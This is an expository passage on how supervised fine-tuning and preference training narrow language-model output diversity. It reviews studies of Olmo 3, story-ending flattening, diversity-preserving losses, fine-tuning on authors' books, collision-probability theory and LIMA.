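SFT gives the model one answer to copy. Creative writing is an obvious place to look for harm from this, because good stories written from the same prompt may have almost nothing in common. Good summaries of the same Reddit post tend to be more alike because they report the same facts. Researchers can use the Olmo 3 checkpoints to measure how much variety the model loses during SFT and how much it loses later.

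### Ten good openings

Suppose a story prompt has ten equally good openings and the training set contains one of them. A model that always writes that opening has a loss of zero, while a model that gives each of the ten a probability of 0.1 has a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.30. Training therefore pushes the second model towards the single opening. Someone who wants one story would be equally happy with either model, but someone who asks for twenty would much prefer the second because its openings vary.

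In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojić and colleagues (2025) describe an experience familiar to teachers whose students use language models for assignments. Any one text may seem original, but reading several from the same prompt is deflating. For example, they had GPT-4 continue the beginning of Kafka's short story "Give It Up" 100 times. They describe repetition both in single words, such as "bakery", and in the plot, which counting words does not reveal.

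Readers notice the similarity too. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with stories that models wrote from the same prompts. Annotators read a reference story and chose which of two others was closer to it. They consistently judged the human stories to be less alike than the models' stories, and stories from the same model to be especially similar. Telling the model what to avoid did little to make the stories more varied, and neither did changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.

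Likelihood training favours variety when the demonstrations contain it, so the calculation with one recorded opening makes the method look worse than it is. If ten writers answered the prompt and each chose a different opening, the model that spreads its probability evenly across the openings would have the lowest possible loss, as did the model that matched how often people wrote "beach" and "seaside".

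SFT datasets usually have only one answer per prompt, so the model has to learn from other story prompts that openings vary. With few examples, it may memorise the answers instead. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises the standard loss for encouraging a model to concentrate on the few answers it has seen when the dataset is relatively small. Demonstrations that are all alike can cause the same problem even in a large dataset, because a model that fits them perfectly will write similar stories too.

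### Sixteen stories for every prompt

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics, programming and story writing. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

The Olmo 3 family has two main lines. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat line, answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. For a third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

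To measure semantic diversity, the researchers converted the answers into embeddings and averaged the cosine distance between every pair. A score of zero means that all 16 answers have the same embedding. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
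| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

They also calculated the Vendi score, a more intuitive measure that gives the effective number of distinct answers. Suppose the 16 stories form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between groups. The table of similarities between the stories, divided by 16, then has two non-zero eigenvalues, both 0.5. The entropy of these eigenvalues is log 2, and the score is the exponential of that entropy, 2. If all 16 stories were unrelated, the score would be 16.

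A language model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, compared each model's stories with the base model's. These are the results for story prompts:

| Model | Semantic diversity | Effective number of stories | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
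| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six models | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

In both lines, most of the narrowing in stories and most of the improvement in their quality had happened by the end of SFT. But the judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a model for writing much the same story 16 times.

The trained models' stories became more alike in what they were broadly about, but not in their wording. On a measure of how many different word sequences the 16 stories contained, the Think line's score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 at the end, though the base model's low score may partly reflect phrases repeated within a story. In a test for contradictions, the final models' stories also still differed logically from one another.

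Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless. A base model may respond to a story prompt with another prompt or with made-up forum comments, and each such failure counts as variety. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated that when they counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics and less than 10% on one programming test. Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so there is no such figure for them, and the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 is best read as an upper limit on the loss of good stories.

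### Two teachers for the demonstrations

Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million examples in the Think line's SFT data. If these teachers' stories are alike, the student's will be too, even if the loss does not itself favour a single answer.

The history of the chat line supports this explanation. Its SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not the base model, and used about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the combined result of two rounds of SFT. Diversity fell to 38% of the base model's level after the first round, then rose to 62% after the second.

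This wasn't a clean test of whether the number of teachers matters, because the new data also left out the reasoning and added tasks such as calling software functions. The researchers also acknowledge that retraining a model that has already narrowed may have effects of its own. Stories benefited much less than most tasks. The first round of SFT cut their semantic diversity by 0.300, and the second restored 0.036, or 12% of the loss. The stories from the extra sources may have been similar, or the dataset may have included too few stories to make a difference. Testing this would require fine-tuning an Olmo model on stories by many different people.

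Two other explanations, reasoning before writing and low temperature, fit the results poorly. Story diversity rose only from 0.199 to 0.245 when the researchers made the final model skip its reasoning, which might have led the Think models to the same plan each time. Every model ran at a temperature of 0.6, lower than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model produced an effective 7.9 different stories instead of 6.9, so the low temperature had slightly reduced the gap.

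RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories were hardly better than the base model's. It was rewarded for mathematics, code, following instructions and general tasks, but not specifically for good fiction. Its results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning could improve stories without making them less varied.

### Finishing stories from The New Yorker

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared story endings written by Olmo models with those written by humans. They used 3,023 stories published in The New Yorker between 1945 and 2019, 230 from guided writing workshops, and 100 that amateurs had published on the website StoryStar. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its sentences and had four Olmo checkpoints with 32 billion parameters finish it, five times each.

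They first measured how evenly a story moves between subjects. They turned each sentence into an embedding, calculated the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. A story with distances of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 scores zero, while one with distances of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4 scores 0.28, although the average distance is the same. A high score means the story stays with one subject for a while and then jumps to another.

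A classifier also labelled the main emotion in each sentence, and another model measured writing style separately from content. The results for The New Yorker were:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic movement | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
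| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Thematic movement was 8% less uneven than in human writing for the base model, 15% less after SFT and 22% less for the final model. The final model's average step was slightly longer than a human writer's, but its steps varied less in length. When the researchers shuffled the sentences, the unevenness score fell by 0.023 for human endings and by 0.005 for the final model's. Sentence order therefore accounted for much more of the unevenness in the human endings.

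SFT did better on emotion. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together accounted for 41% of human sentences, 79% of the base model's and 37% of the SFT-only model's. DPO then cut the share to 22%. By this measure, the SFT-only model was the closest of the four to the human writers, although it wrote only about half as much conflict as they did. The paper describes the final model as further from human writing than the base model on all three emotional measures, but its figures support this only for neutral sentences.

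The final model also adapted less to the kind of story it was finishing. The share of emotionally charged sentences varied by 17.8 percentage points across the three collections in human endings, but by 3.3 points in the final model's endings. The New Yorker stories changed most because they had been furthest from the model's usual style.

Li, Zhu and colleagues argue against seeing this as good editing, because professional editors had worked on the New Yorker stories and the trained models moved away from those stories. Still, an editor might also cut melodrama and smooth out erratic passages. No readers judged the endings, so the study does not establish that people find them duller. The emotion classifier was right on only 66% of its test sentences. Its errors affected both human and model writing, and the researchers calculate that they would make the gaps look smaller.

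The share of emotionally charged sentences in New Yorker endings fell similarly between base model and finished assistant in three other model families. It dropped from 68% to 39% for Qwen2.5 32B, from 68% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 33% for Gemma 3 12B. These assistants were only modestly below the human level, so Olmo's much flatter endings may be partly due to its own training recipe. The comparison did not include checkpoints from the stages in between, so it cannot show which stage caused the drop.

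### When the base model gets the same instruction

The base model received only the beginning of a story, while the later checkpoints received it in a chat format with an instruction to finish the story in the same tone and style. The difference between the base model and the SFT checkpoint therefore reflects both training and prompting. To separate these effects, the researchers gave the base model the instruction as ordinary text. They recalculated the scores on matched stories, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

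For The New Yorker, adding the instruction accounted for more than nine-tenths of the apparent effect of SFT on variation in style. Variation between stories was 3.02 times the human level when the base model was given only the story, 0.70 times with the instruction, and 0.52 times after SFT. In the other two collections, the instruction made little difference. In the StoryStar stories, SFT raised variation in style from 1.01 to 1.45 times the human level, and DPO then cut it to 0.31.

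On thematic movement, the base model scored 0.100 when given the instruction, almost the same as human writers (0.101). SFT reduced the score to 0.086 and DPO reduced it further to 0.079, so two-thirds of the loss came at the SFT stage. In the workshop stories, all of the loss came at that stage. A fair comparison therefore makes SFT look less harmful to variety of style and more harmful to thematic movement.

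The study also compared the five endings that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. Their variation in style was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT and 0.37 times after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues, who also compared answers to the same prompt, found that SFT caused most of the loss, but they measured variation in meaning rather than style, so the two results are compatible. The tasks also differed, since a model that continues half a story is given its characters and setting, whereas one that starts from a short prompt has to invent them. The temperatures were far apart too, at 1.2 and 0.6.

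### The earlier case against RLHF

Earlier studies mostly blamed the later stages of training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT with RLHF on summarising and following instructions, using two base models. RLHF made the answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but it worked better on inputs unlike those in the training data. Kirk and Mediratta said in their conference slides that neither method is always better.

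A comparison between SFT and RLHF cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed. Of the base model's story diversity, the Olmo 3 chat line lost 49% in SFT, 9% in DPO and 4% in reinforcement learning. The later losses are consistent with the finding that preference training narrows the answers further, but most of the loss came during SFT.

The stages may also affect different kinds of variety. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguished between how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token and how much its finished answers differ. A model can spread its probability widely at almost every token and still tell the same story each time. SFT and training on rewards had different effects on the two kinds of variety.

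Some of the best-known habits of model fiction seem to come from preference data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using only five prompts. A set of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. The words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and terms for lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. They are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used.

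Stories of this kind were rare even among the stories used in post-training, many of which featured copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small dataset can have a disproportionate effect when developers combine it with a powerful alignment algorithm. Finding the words in a dataset is weaker evidence than retraining without it would be, but it suggests that more varied SFT demonstrations would not get rid of Elias.

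### A loss that leaves room for alternatives

If some of the narrowing comes from the SFT loss, a different loss should reduce it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed one called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation) in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. In their example, the training data contains the sentence "I like coffee". SFT keeps raising the probability of "coffee" towards 1, which lowers the probability of every other word, including equally sensible ones such as "tea".

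Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration uses the third. In one step, SFT raises the score behind the third word's probability in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the other scores in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The simplest version of GEM lowers only the score of the first word, which is currently the most probable, and stops once the demonstration's word has become the most probable. Always picking the most probable word would then reproduce the demonstration, but the alternatives would keep much of their probability.

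The full method replaces this abrupt stop with a gradual one. It raises each probability to the power 1/β, where β is a setting between 0 and 1, rescales the results to add up to 1, and uses them to set how much probability to take from each word. Suppose "coffee" has reached 0.9 and "tea" has 0.1. SFT pushes "tea" down with a strength of 0.1. With β at 0.5, GEM squares the probabilities to get 0.81 and 0.01, and after rescaling, the push on "tea" is about 0.012. Unlikely alternatives therefore lose their remaining probability much more slowly than under SFT.

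With Llama 3.1 8B, GEM scored 5 points higher than ordinary SFT in chat and 8 points higher in programming when the model could make repeated attempts. It often needed half as many attempts to match the other methods. It also reduced the loss of pretrained abilities by 83%, which fits the idea that SFT damages knowledge by suppressing every alternative to the demonstration.

GEM did less well in a later comparison on mathematics. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) argue that variety is useful only where the model has a real choice, and harmful where only one word or number is acceptable. Their method leaves the usual loss unchanged when the model's two or three most likely tokens already have most of the probability. Otherwise, it adds a penalty of (p − ½)², where p is the probability of the demonstration's token. When p is 0.9, the penalty reduces the push towards certainty from 0.1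 to about 0.03.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, already a finished assistant, with each loss and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The overlap score measures how much wording the model's answers to competition problems had in common after SFT, so a lower score means more variety. The other two columns give average results on eight mathematics tests.

| Loss | Overlap between answers | Score after SFT | Score after reinforcement learning |
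|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 43.12 | 22.25% | 35.65% |
| DFT | 51.26 | 25.43% | 30.95% |
| GEM | 38.53 | 20.58% | 32.66% |
| SED-SFT | 35.57 | 22.04% | 37.71% |

DFT, which gives unlikely words less weight, made the answers more alike, as expected from its formula. It was the most accurate after SFT but the least accurate after reinforcement learning, which depends on the model trying different solutions. GEM made the answers more varied but less accurate at both stages. SED-SFT gave the most varied answers with almost no loss of accuracy after SFT, and it had the best final score. With a Qwen model, its final lead over ordinary SFT was smaller (57.20% against 56.00%).

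In mathematics, reinforcement learning can sort through the extra variety because a program can check which solutions are right, but fiction has no such check. A loss that preserves the base model's alternatives would keep its failed openings along with its good ones, and someone would still have to choose between them.

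## Plain fine-tuning on human writing: authors' books and survey answers

GEM and SED-SFT change the loss to keep a model's outputs varied. Two groups of researchers kept the ordinary loss and instead trained models on text by the people they wanted the models to match. In one experiment, readers came to prefer the model's prose to that of trained writers. In the other, the model's answers became about as varied as people's. Both results are evidence against the claim that likelihood training cannot handle tasks with many good answers.

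### Fifty authors and 28 imitators

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Virginia Woolf. Five doctoral students in English literature helped prepare a brief for each author. It contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of another passage, from which the writer had to write a new version. The writers chose their authors, had no deadline and earned $75 per passage. Three writers wrote a passage for each author, making 150 in total.

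In the first part of the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, worked from the same briefs without extra training. For the second part, the researchers picked 30 living authors and bought their e-books. They split the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then used the description as the prompt and the author's text as the demonstration. This technique, called instruction back-translation, produces SFT data without anyone writing new answers.

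The researchers then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the test passage. They trained for one pass through the data for four authors with many or long books and three passes for the rest.

The 28 writers also served as expert judges, but never of their own work. Another 516 judges were college-educated general readers in Britain and the United States. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, in random order and without labels, and chose one. Judges saw only these two passages when judging quality, but also saw the original when judging fidelity to the author's style.

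### What the readers chose

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Experts judging style chose the fine-tuned passage about 200 times out of 270. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the odds were 200/70, or 2.86, for the fine-tuned passage and 70/200, or 0.35, for the human one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 8.16, where 1 would mean no preference. Because the two passages compete directly, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes the preference look stronger than it was. The fine-tuned passage won about three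 times in four, while ordinary odds of 8.16 would mean about eight wins in nine.

The prompted results average three models, but only GPT-4o was fine-tuned. Experts preferred GPT-4o's writing in 19% of quality judgements with prompting alone and 58% after fine-tuning. For style, the share rose from 32% to 74%. The 58% preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 64%.

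Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reported the same contest with 131 general readers and decided each pair by majority vote, which widens the margins. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62.2% afterwards.

These results rest on only 30 fine-tuned passages, one from each model, and judges compared each passage with three human versions. The confidence intervals account for differences between readers but not for the chance that a model's single passage was unusually good or bad. The share of style judgements favouring the AI ranged from 18% for Tony Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay, but one passage each is too little to show that Tulathimutte is harder to imitate.

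SFT sometimes produced ungrammatical text, so the researchers had the ordinary GPT-4o correct errors and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. They also regenerated passages that copied the author's words or left out part of the brief. The human passages apparently had no such correction, since one of the published examples contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". Editing may have contributed to the experts' small preference on quality, but it is less likely to explain the large gain in style, because the ordinary GPT-4o's own imitations had done badly.

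### Clichés and the assistant's voice

One brief came from Han Kang's *The White Book*, in which a woman gives birth alone in early winter and the baby dies. With prompting alone, GPT-4o wrote that pain "ripped through her body like a jagged knife" and compared the child's life to a candle flickering in the wind. The fine-tuned version wrote that the woman filled "the biggest rice bowl" with water and put it on the gas burner.

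Chakrabarty and colleagues measured such differences by the percentage of words in each passage that belonged to clichés. A Claude model proposed the clichés, and only those that two researchers separately accepted were counted. The researchers also ran the passages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, or one in 30.

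Among the prompted passages, experts disliked those that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of this relationship. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference by removing quirks such as clichés. This can only be part of the explanation, because all the stylistic features they measured together accounted for about a quarter of the relationship. General readers' preference for the AI passages also grew after fine-tuning, even though they had not minded detectable AI text before. Many readers may have noticed that the new passages sounded more like the author.

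GPT-4o had already been trained as an assistant when the experiment began. It kept its usual style when prompted with 20 excerpts of literary prose, but largely lost it after SFT on an author's books. Likelihood training therefore doesn't necessarily produce an assistant's stock phrases, and it can remove them when the demonstrations don't contain them. The experiment can't show which stage of OpenAI's training introduced these phrases.

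It also doesn't show that likelihood training is the best way to learn from books, since no model learned from the same books by another method. Even the comparison with prompting changes both the method and how much of each author's work the model is given. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average.

### Why the fine-tuning was cheap

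Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The model's cost excludes the work of steering it and editing its text into a book.

The cost is low because the authors had already written the demonstrations. The model that imitated Haruki Murakami was trained on 22 books. If each had 65,000 words, commissioning as much new text at the writers' rate would cost about $360,000. Less text might be enough, since the models with the least training text (about 0.9 million tokens) did no worse on average than those with the most (10.9 million).

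Developers may also have to pay for the right to use the books. Many authors are suing AI companies for using their work, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate a particular author should not count as fair use under US copyright law. Books are therefore a cheap alternative to hiring experts only as long as developers can use them without a costly licence.

### Preference is not originality

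The briefs supplied the characters and events, so the models did not have to invent a story, unlike the Olmo 3 models, whose stories became more alike. A 450-word passage is also too short to test whether a writer can develop a plot or sustain a character. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that their conclusions do not extend to longer work, and that trained writers may not be especially good mimics.

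Readers may also favor prose that is easy to read. General readers often praised passages for flowing well or being clear. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. General readers agreed with each other about quality barely more often than chance. Experts agreed much more often, but one, after learning which passages were AI-written, worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique".

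The study also does not show how varied the fine-tuned models' writing is. Measuring that would require comparing many model answers with many human answers to the same prompt.

### Counting matching answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, made such a comparison. They measured variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. To calculate it, one squares the probability of each answer and adds up the results:

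collision probability = Σ p(answer)²

If people split evenly between two answers, their collision probability is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.50. A model that gives the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10% has a collision probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the people's, which is 1.64.

A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than those of the people it is meant to represent (mode collapse), and a ratio below 1 means that they vary more (over-dispersion). Long answers are rarely identical, so for these the researchers replaced exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

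The ratio measures only how varied the answers are. If 90% of people say yes and 90% of a model's answers are no, the ratio is still 1, although the model is badly wrong about what people think.

### How the loss limits the gap

Skobelev and colleagues proved that a model cannot come close to the lowest possible loss and still have the wrong amount of variety. As with a student and its teacher, the part of the average loss that training can reduce is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrations' source and the model. The proof shows that the difference between the two collision probabilities is never larger than the square root of this divergence:

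|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

The proof considers pairs of answers because a collision probability is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, of two independent answers. The collision probabilities of two sources differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs, which is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Because the two answers are independent, the divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers. The factors of two cancel, which gives the formula above.

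In the example with two answers, the KL divergence is 0.51 and its square root is 0.71. The actual difference in collision probability is 0.32, well within the limit. As training brings the divergence towards zero, the difference must also approach zero.

With little data, a model can err in either direction. Suppose people split 50/50, and training on different small samples gives a 60/40 model half the time and a 40/60 model the other half. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for people, so its answers vary slightly too little. Random variation between training runs always raises the ratio in this way.

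Suppose people split 90/10, but a model that began at 50/50 has only reached 70/30. The model's collision probability is 0.58, against 0.82 for people. The ratio is 0.71, so the model's answers vary more than people's do.

The researchers tested this by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one language, the models had too much variety with the smallest training sets but too little at most other sizes. In the other, models that started out favouring common words had an average collision ratio of about 4.5 after training on 500 sequences. SFT does not inherently increase or reduce variety, but in these tests models trained on too little data usually had less variety than they should.

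Preference training differs because its ideal model need not match people. In RLHF with the usual penalty, the ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model matches people at 50/50, the penalty has a weight of 1, and the first answer's reward is 2 points higher than the second's. The first answer becomes e², or 7.4, times as likely as the second, a split of 88/12. The collision ratio is then 1.58, and collecting more comparisons would not lower it. Skobelev and colleagues make this distinction in theory but do not test whether the rewards developers use have this effect.

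### Survey answers and computer programs

For the first test with human data, the researchers used three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a person by features such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. The demonstration was the letter that a real respondent with those features had chosen. The researchers fine-tuned two Gemma models from Google and two Qwen models from Alibaba, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They did this by training a small set of added weights.

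The second test used Python programs that people had submitted to programming contests and judges had accepted. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems. To compare two programs, the researchers converted each into a tree representing its structure and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into the other.

The table gives the median collision ratio before fine-tuning and after training on all the data. The survey columns show the range across the three surveys.

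| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | Programs, before | Programs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Three of the four models began with far too little variety in their survey answers, and ordinary SFT corrected this. The larger Qwen model initially varied too little on surveys and too much in programming, so mode collapse can depend on the task. SFT moved its variety on both tasks towards the human level.

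The models also learned which answers people gave. Before training, 32% to 76% of the probability in a typical prediction would have had to move to match the real answers, depending on the model and survey. After training, only 6% to 11% would have had to move. Some of those real answers came from respondents in the training data. When the researchers used only respondents whose answers were not used to train the models or check their progress, the median collision ratios were still between 1.03 and 1.08.

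Training on a small dataset could move a model's variety further from the human level. The smaller Qwen model began with almost exactly the right variety on the General Social Survey, but its ratio to the human level rose to 2.22 with little training data before falling back. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every median was within 10% of the human level. For the General Social Survey, that is about eight answers per question, mostly from people with different descriptions. The models therefore did not need many answers to the same prompt, because they could learn how much people disagree from other prompts. A model trained on one story per prompt would have to do the same.

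The programming results are weaker evidence. The researchers did not check whether the programs solved the problems, so some of the variety in all four models' programs may consist of different mistakes. They also compared only programs that Python could parse. Before fine-tuning, just 13.5% of the larger Qwen model's outputs could be parsed, largely because its default settings made it write out its reasoning first.

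All four models had also been trained as assistants before this fine-tuning. The study shows that SFT can restore variety that earlier training had removed, but it did not test the effect of a first round of SFT on a base model.

### Text from the right people

Choosing a letter is much easier to learn than writing a story. For longer texts, the divergence in the formula is the sum of the divergences at every token. Since two collision probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the limit is informative only when this sum is below 1. A passage of 450 words has about 600 tokens, so the average divergence per token would have to be below 0.0017. If a model matched people except that it gave 1% of its probability to words nobody would use, its divergence would be 0.01 per token, about six times too high. Enough data would still, in principle, bring the variety of a model's stories to the human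 level, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how much data that would take.

The theory also implies that SFT moves a model towards the variety of the source of its demonstrations. For Olmo 3 Think, that source was just two other models. Human authors can be a narrow source too. A model trained only on Han Kang's books might match her range exactly and still write far less varied fiction than a hundred novelists. The developer of a general assistant would need demonstrations from many writers, in roughly the proportions in which their styles should appear, and no survey office has collected such a sample of fiction.

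## Datasets of a thousand examples: copied style and long answers

Most assistants answer every question in much the same voice, so their developers often want demonstrations that cover many subjects in a single style. In *LIMA* (short for "less is more for alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few such demonstrations would be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. People often liked the resulting model's answers as much as those of the leading assistants of the day, and the experiment became the best-known evidence that SFT teaches a model the form of an answer rather than its content.

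### A thousand chosen answers

Three-quarters of the examples came from websites: 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves and took 50 examples from a public collection. They wanted varied prompts but uniform answers, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person. They often began their own answers by acknowledging the question.

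LIMA's researchers also dropped Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, and the wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens. Across the whole dataset, answers averaged about 685 tokens before the researchers trimmed the longest texts. The thousand answers therefore totaled about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than the 620,000 in InstructGPT's demonstrations, which included about fourteen times as many answers.

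Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Claude, 58% for Google's Bard and 65% for OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of cases. DaVinci003 had been through RLHF, but it also had a different base model, so LIMA's lead doesn't show that SFT is the better method. Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same LLaMA model on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. People liked the resulting model's answers less than LIMA's.

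The LIMA paper's explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. Some of the paper's other tests fit this idea. Training a smaller model on sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve its answers, as rated by ChatGPT. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's thousand single answers raised the share of excellent replies in ten test chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

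### How much a base model needs to be told

Critics soon found tasks for which a thousand general examples were not enough. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's data with the same model trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. The task-specific examples gave much better results on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions.

Part of the dispute was about words, since the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "abilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable:

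complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a chosen score

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights. The model itself and standard software libraries don't count towards its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that with a base model, short programs can do many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. Fine-tuning on a few examples and writing a good prompt are both ways to produce a short program.

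A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough for the base version of Olmo 3 32B to score 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo's score to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Its developers' post-training then raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of that gain may come from the data, because the post-training included the training set for the same test. A small dataset can bring out much of what a base model can do, but the best results may require far more information.

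### Which words change

If SFT mainly teaches form, it should change few word choices, and mostly those that affect style. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and other base models on datasets ranging from LIMA's 1,000 examples to a mixture of 326,000. For each token in a fine-tuned model's answer, they checked how the base model ranked it given the same prompt and preceding tokens. They counted a token as shifted if the base model ranked it fourth or lower.

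The researchers fine-tuned the models in two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while full fine-tuning can change every weight.

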